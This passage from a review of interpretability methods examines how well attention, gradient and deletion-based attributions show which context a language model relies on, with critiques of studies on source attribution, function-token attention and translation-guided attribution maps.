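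Another approach uses questions where the model's answer shows which source it relied on. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) presented a passage that falsely placed the headquarters of the football club Newport County in Ankara, then asked where the club has its headquarters. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, while one that answers "Newport" has relied on what it learned in training.

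They tested five models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how much the five highest importance scores reduced uncertainty about the source. Scores from deleting words one at a time typically reduced it by about 20 per cent. Scores from a single last-layer attention head and from integrated gradients, a gradient-based attribution method, each reduced it by only about 9 per cent. Both of these methods had done well on ordinary deletion tests of faithfulness, so a good result on such a test does not guarantee that an explanation will identify the source of an answer.

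A new method, MechLight, removed about 16.5 per cent of the uncertainty and performed best overall. It searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over the alternative, then uses that head's attention weights. Choosing the head requires knowing whether the answer came from the passage or from memory, which is also what the test is meant to predict, so part of MechLight's advantage may come from how it chooses heads.

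When the prompt contained two long passages, the attention-based methods tended to favour the first, while the deletion and gradient methods tended to favour the second, regardless of which one the model had used. Position can therefore affect tests of whether the model uses the selected tokens, as well as the tokens' grammatical profiles.

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya reported an experiment that changed attention directly. They added a fixed amount to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, attention to these function tokens rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. The effects on behaviour were small or inconsistent:

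| Model | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Better at some short distances, worse at some long ones, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Worse by up to 5 percentage points, based on two runs |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the information at their positions, not through the amount of attention they receive. This conclusion calls for caution, partly because they checked the increase in attention only for tokens five places back, while some of the behavioural results concern distances of 40 to 90.

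The 24 per cent increase is also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. If nothing else changed, attention to function tokens would rise by so little only if they already held almost 80 per cent of it. Changes in later layers might have offset the intervention, or the reported average might include other tokens.

It is also unclear what the percentage points measure. Dangal and Shakya report changes in "degradation", which they define elsewhere as the fall in attention with distance. If they used the same definition here, the experiment again measured attention rather than the models' predictions.

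### Overlap with grammar and translation quality

In *Quantifying the Overlap*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025) asked whether attribution maps that match grammatical labels are also more useful to a translation model. For each token in a sentence, a map marks the most strongly connected token in the sentence's translation. They made maps from an existing model using attention, gradients (which they call saliency) and value zeroing, which removes a token's value vector and measures the change. They then trained new models that used these maps to adjust their attention.

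They measured grammatical overlap as the share of token pairs with the same part of speech that a map marked. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on word sequences shared with a reference translation. The averages over four language pairs are:

| Map | Part-of-speech overlap | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.2 |
| Gradients | 29.0 | 22.8 |
| Value zeroing | 20.5 | 32.1 |
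| Attention | 34.5 | 34.5 |

In all four language pairs, gradients overlapped more with the labels than value zeroing did but helped translation much less. Attention had the highest overlap in every pair and also led to large improvements, so the gradient result does not mean that maps with more overlap are generally less helpful. Three methods are too few to establish a relationship between overlap and helpfulness in either direction.

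The improvements in translation are also unreliable evidence that the model uses the selected tokens. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from pairs of source sentences and translations, and supplied them during testing as well as training. The model therefore received information from the reference translation it was supposed to produce, which would not be available in ordinary use. Maps based only on matching part-of-speech tags had the same advantage and raised the French–English score from 28.8 to 43.5, more than any attribution method did.

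The overlap scores have no chance baseline. Marking one token at random in each row would cover, on average, 4 per cent of the matching pairs with rows of 25 tokens and 2 per cent with rows of 50. The scores can still rank methods on the same sentences, because each method makes the same number of marks. Comparing language pairs would require a baseline for each, since sentence lengths may differ.

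### What a test can say about one output

For a single output, a matched deletion test can show that replacing the selected words made the answer less likely, and that replacing most comparable words had a smaller effect. This is stronger evidence that the model uses those words than a high attention weight or a match with human rationales. However, the result depends on the chosen replacements and on the rest of the text, which may contain other words that support the same answer. One output also cannot show that attention usually selects the words a model relies on. Even if attention were no guide, the selected words would have a larger effect than all of 19 equally suitable control sets in about one output in 20.

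The test identifies which words the answer depends on, but not how the model used them. Suppose a model reads "Ann is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Cat" and correctly names Cat as the shortest. It could have compared the heights or just repeated the last name. Changing "taller" to "shorter" in both sentences would distinguish the two, because the correct answer would become Ann, while repeating the last name would still give Cat.

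If the model then answers "Ann", it might have put all three people in order of height, or it might have looked for the name that appears on only one side of the comparisons. Both procedures depend on the same words and give the same answers here. A set of important words does not show which operations the model performed or in what order, so finding the steps requires intervening on the vectors that the model computes between its input and its answer.
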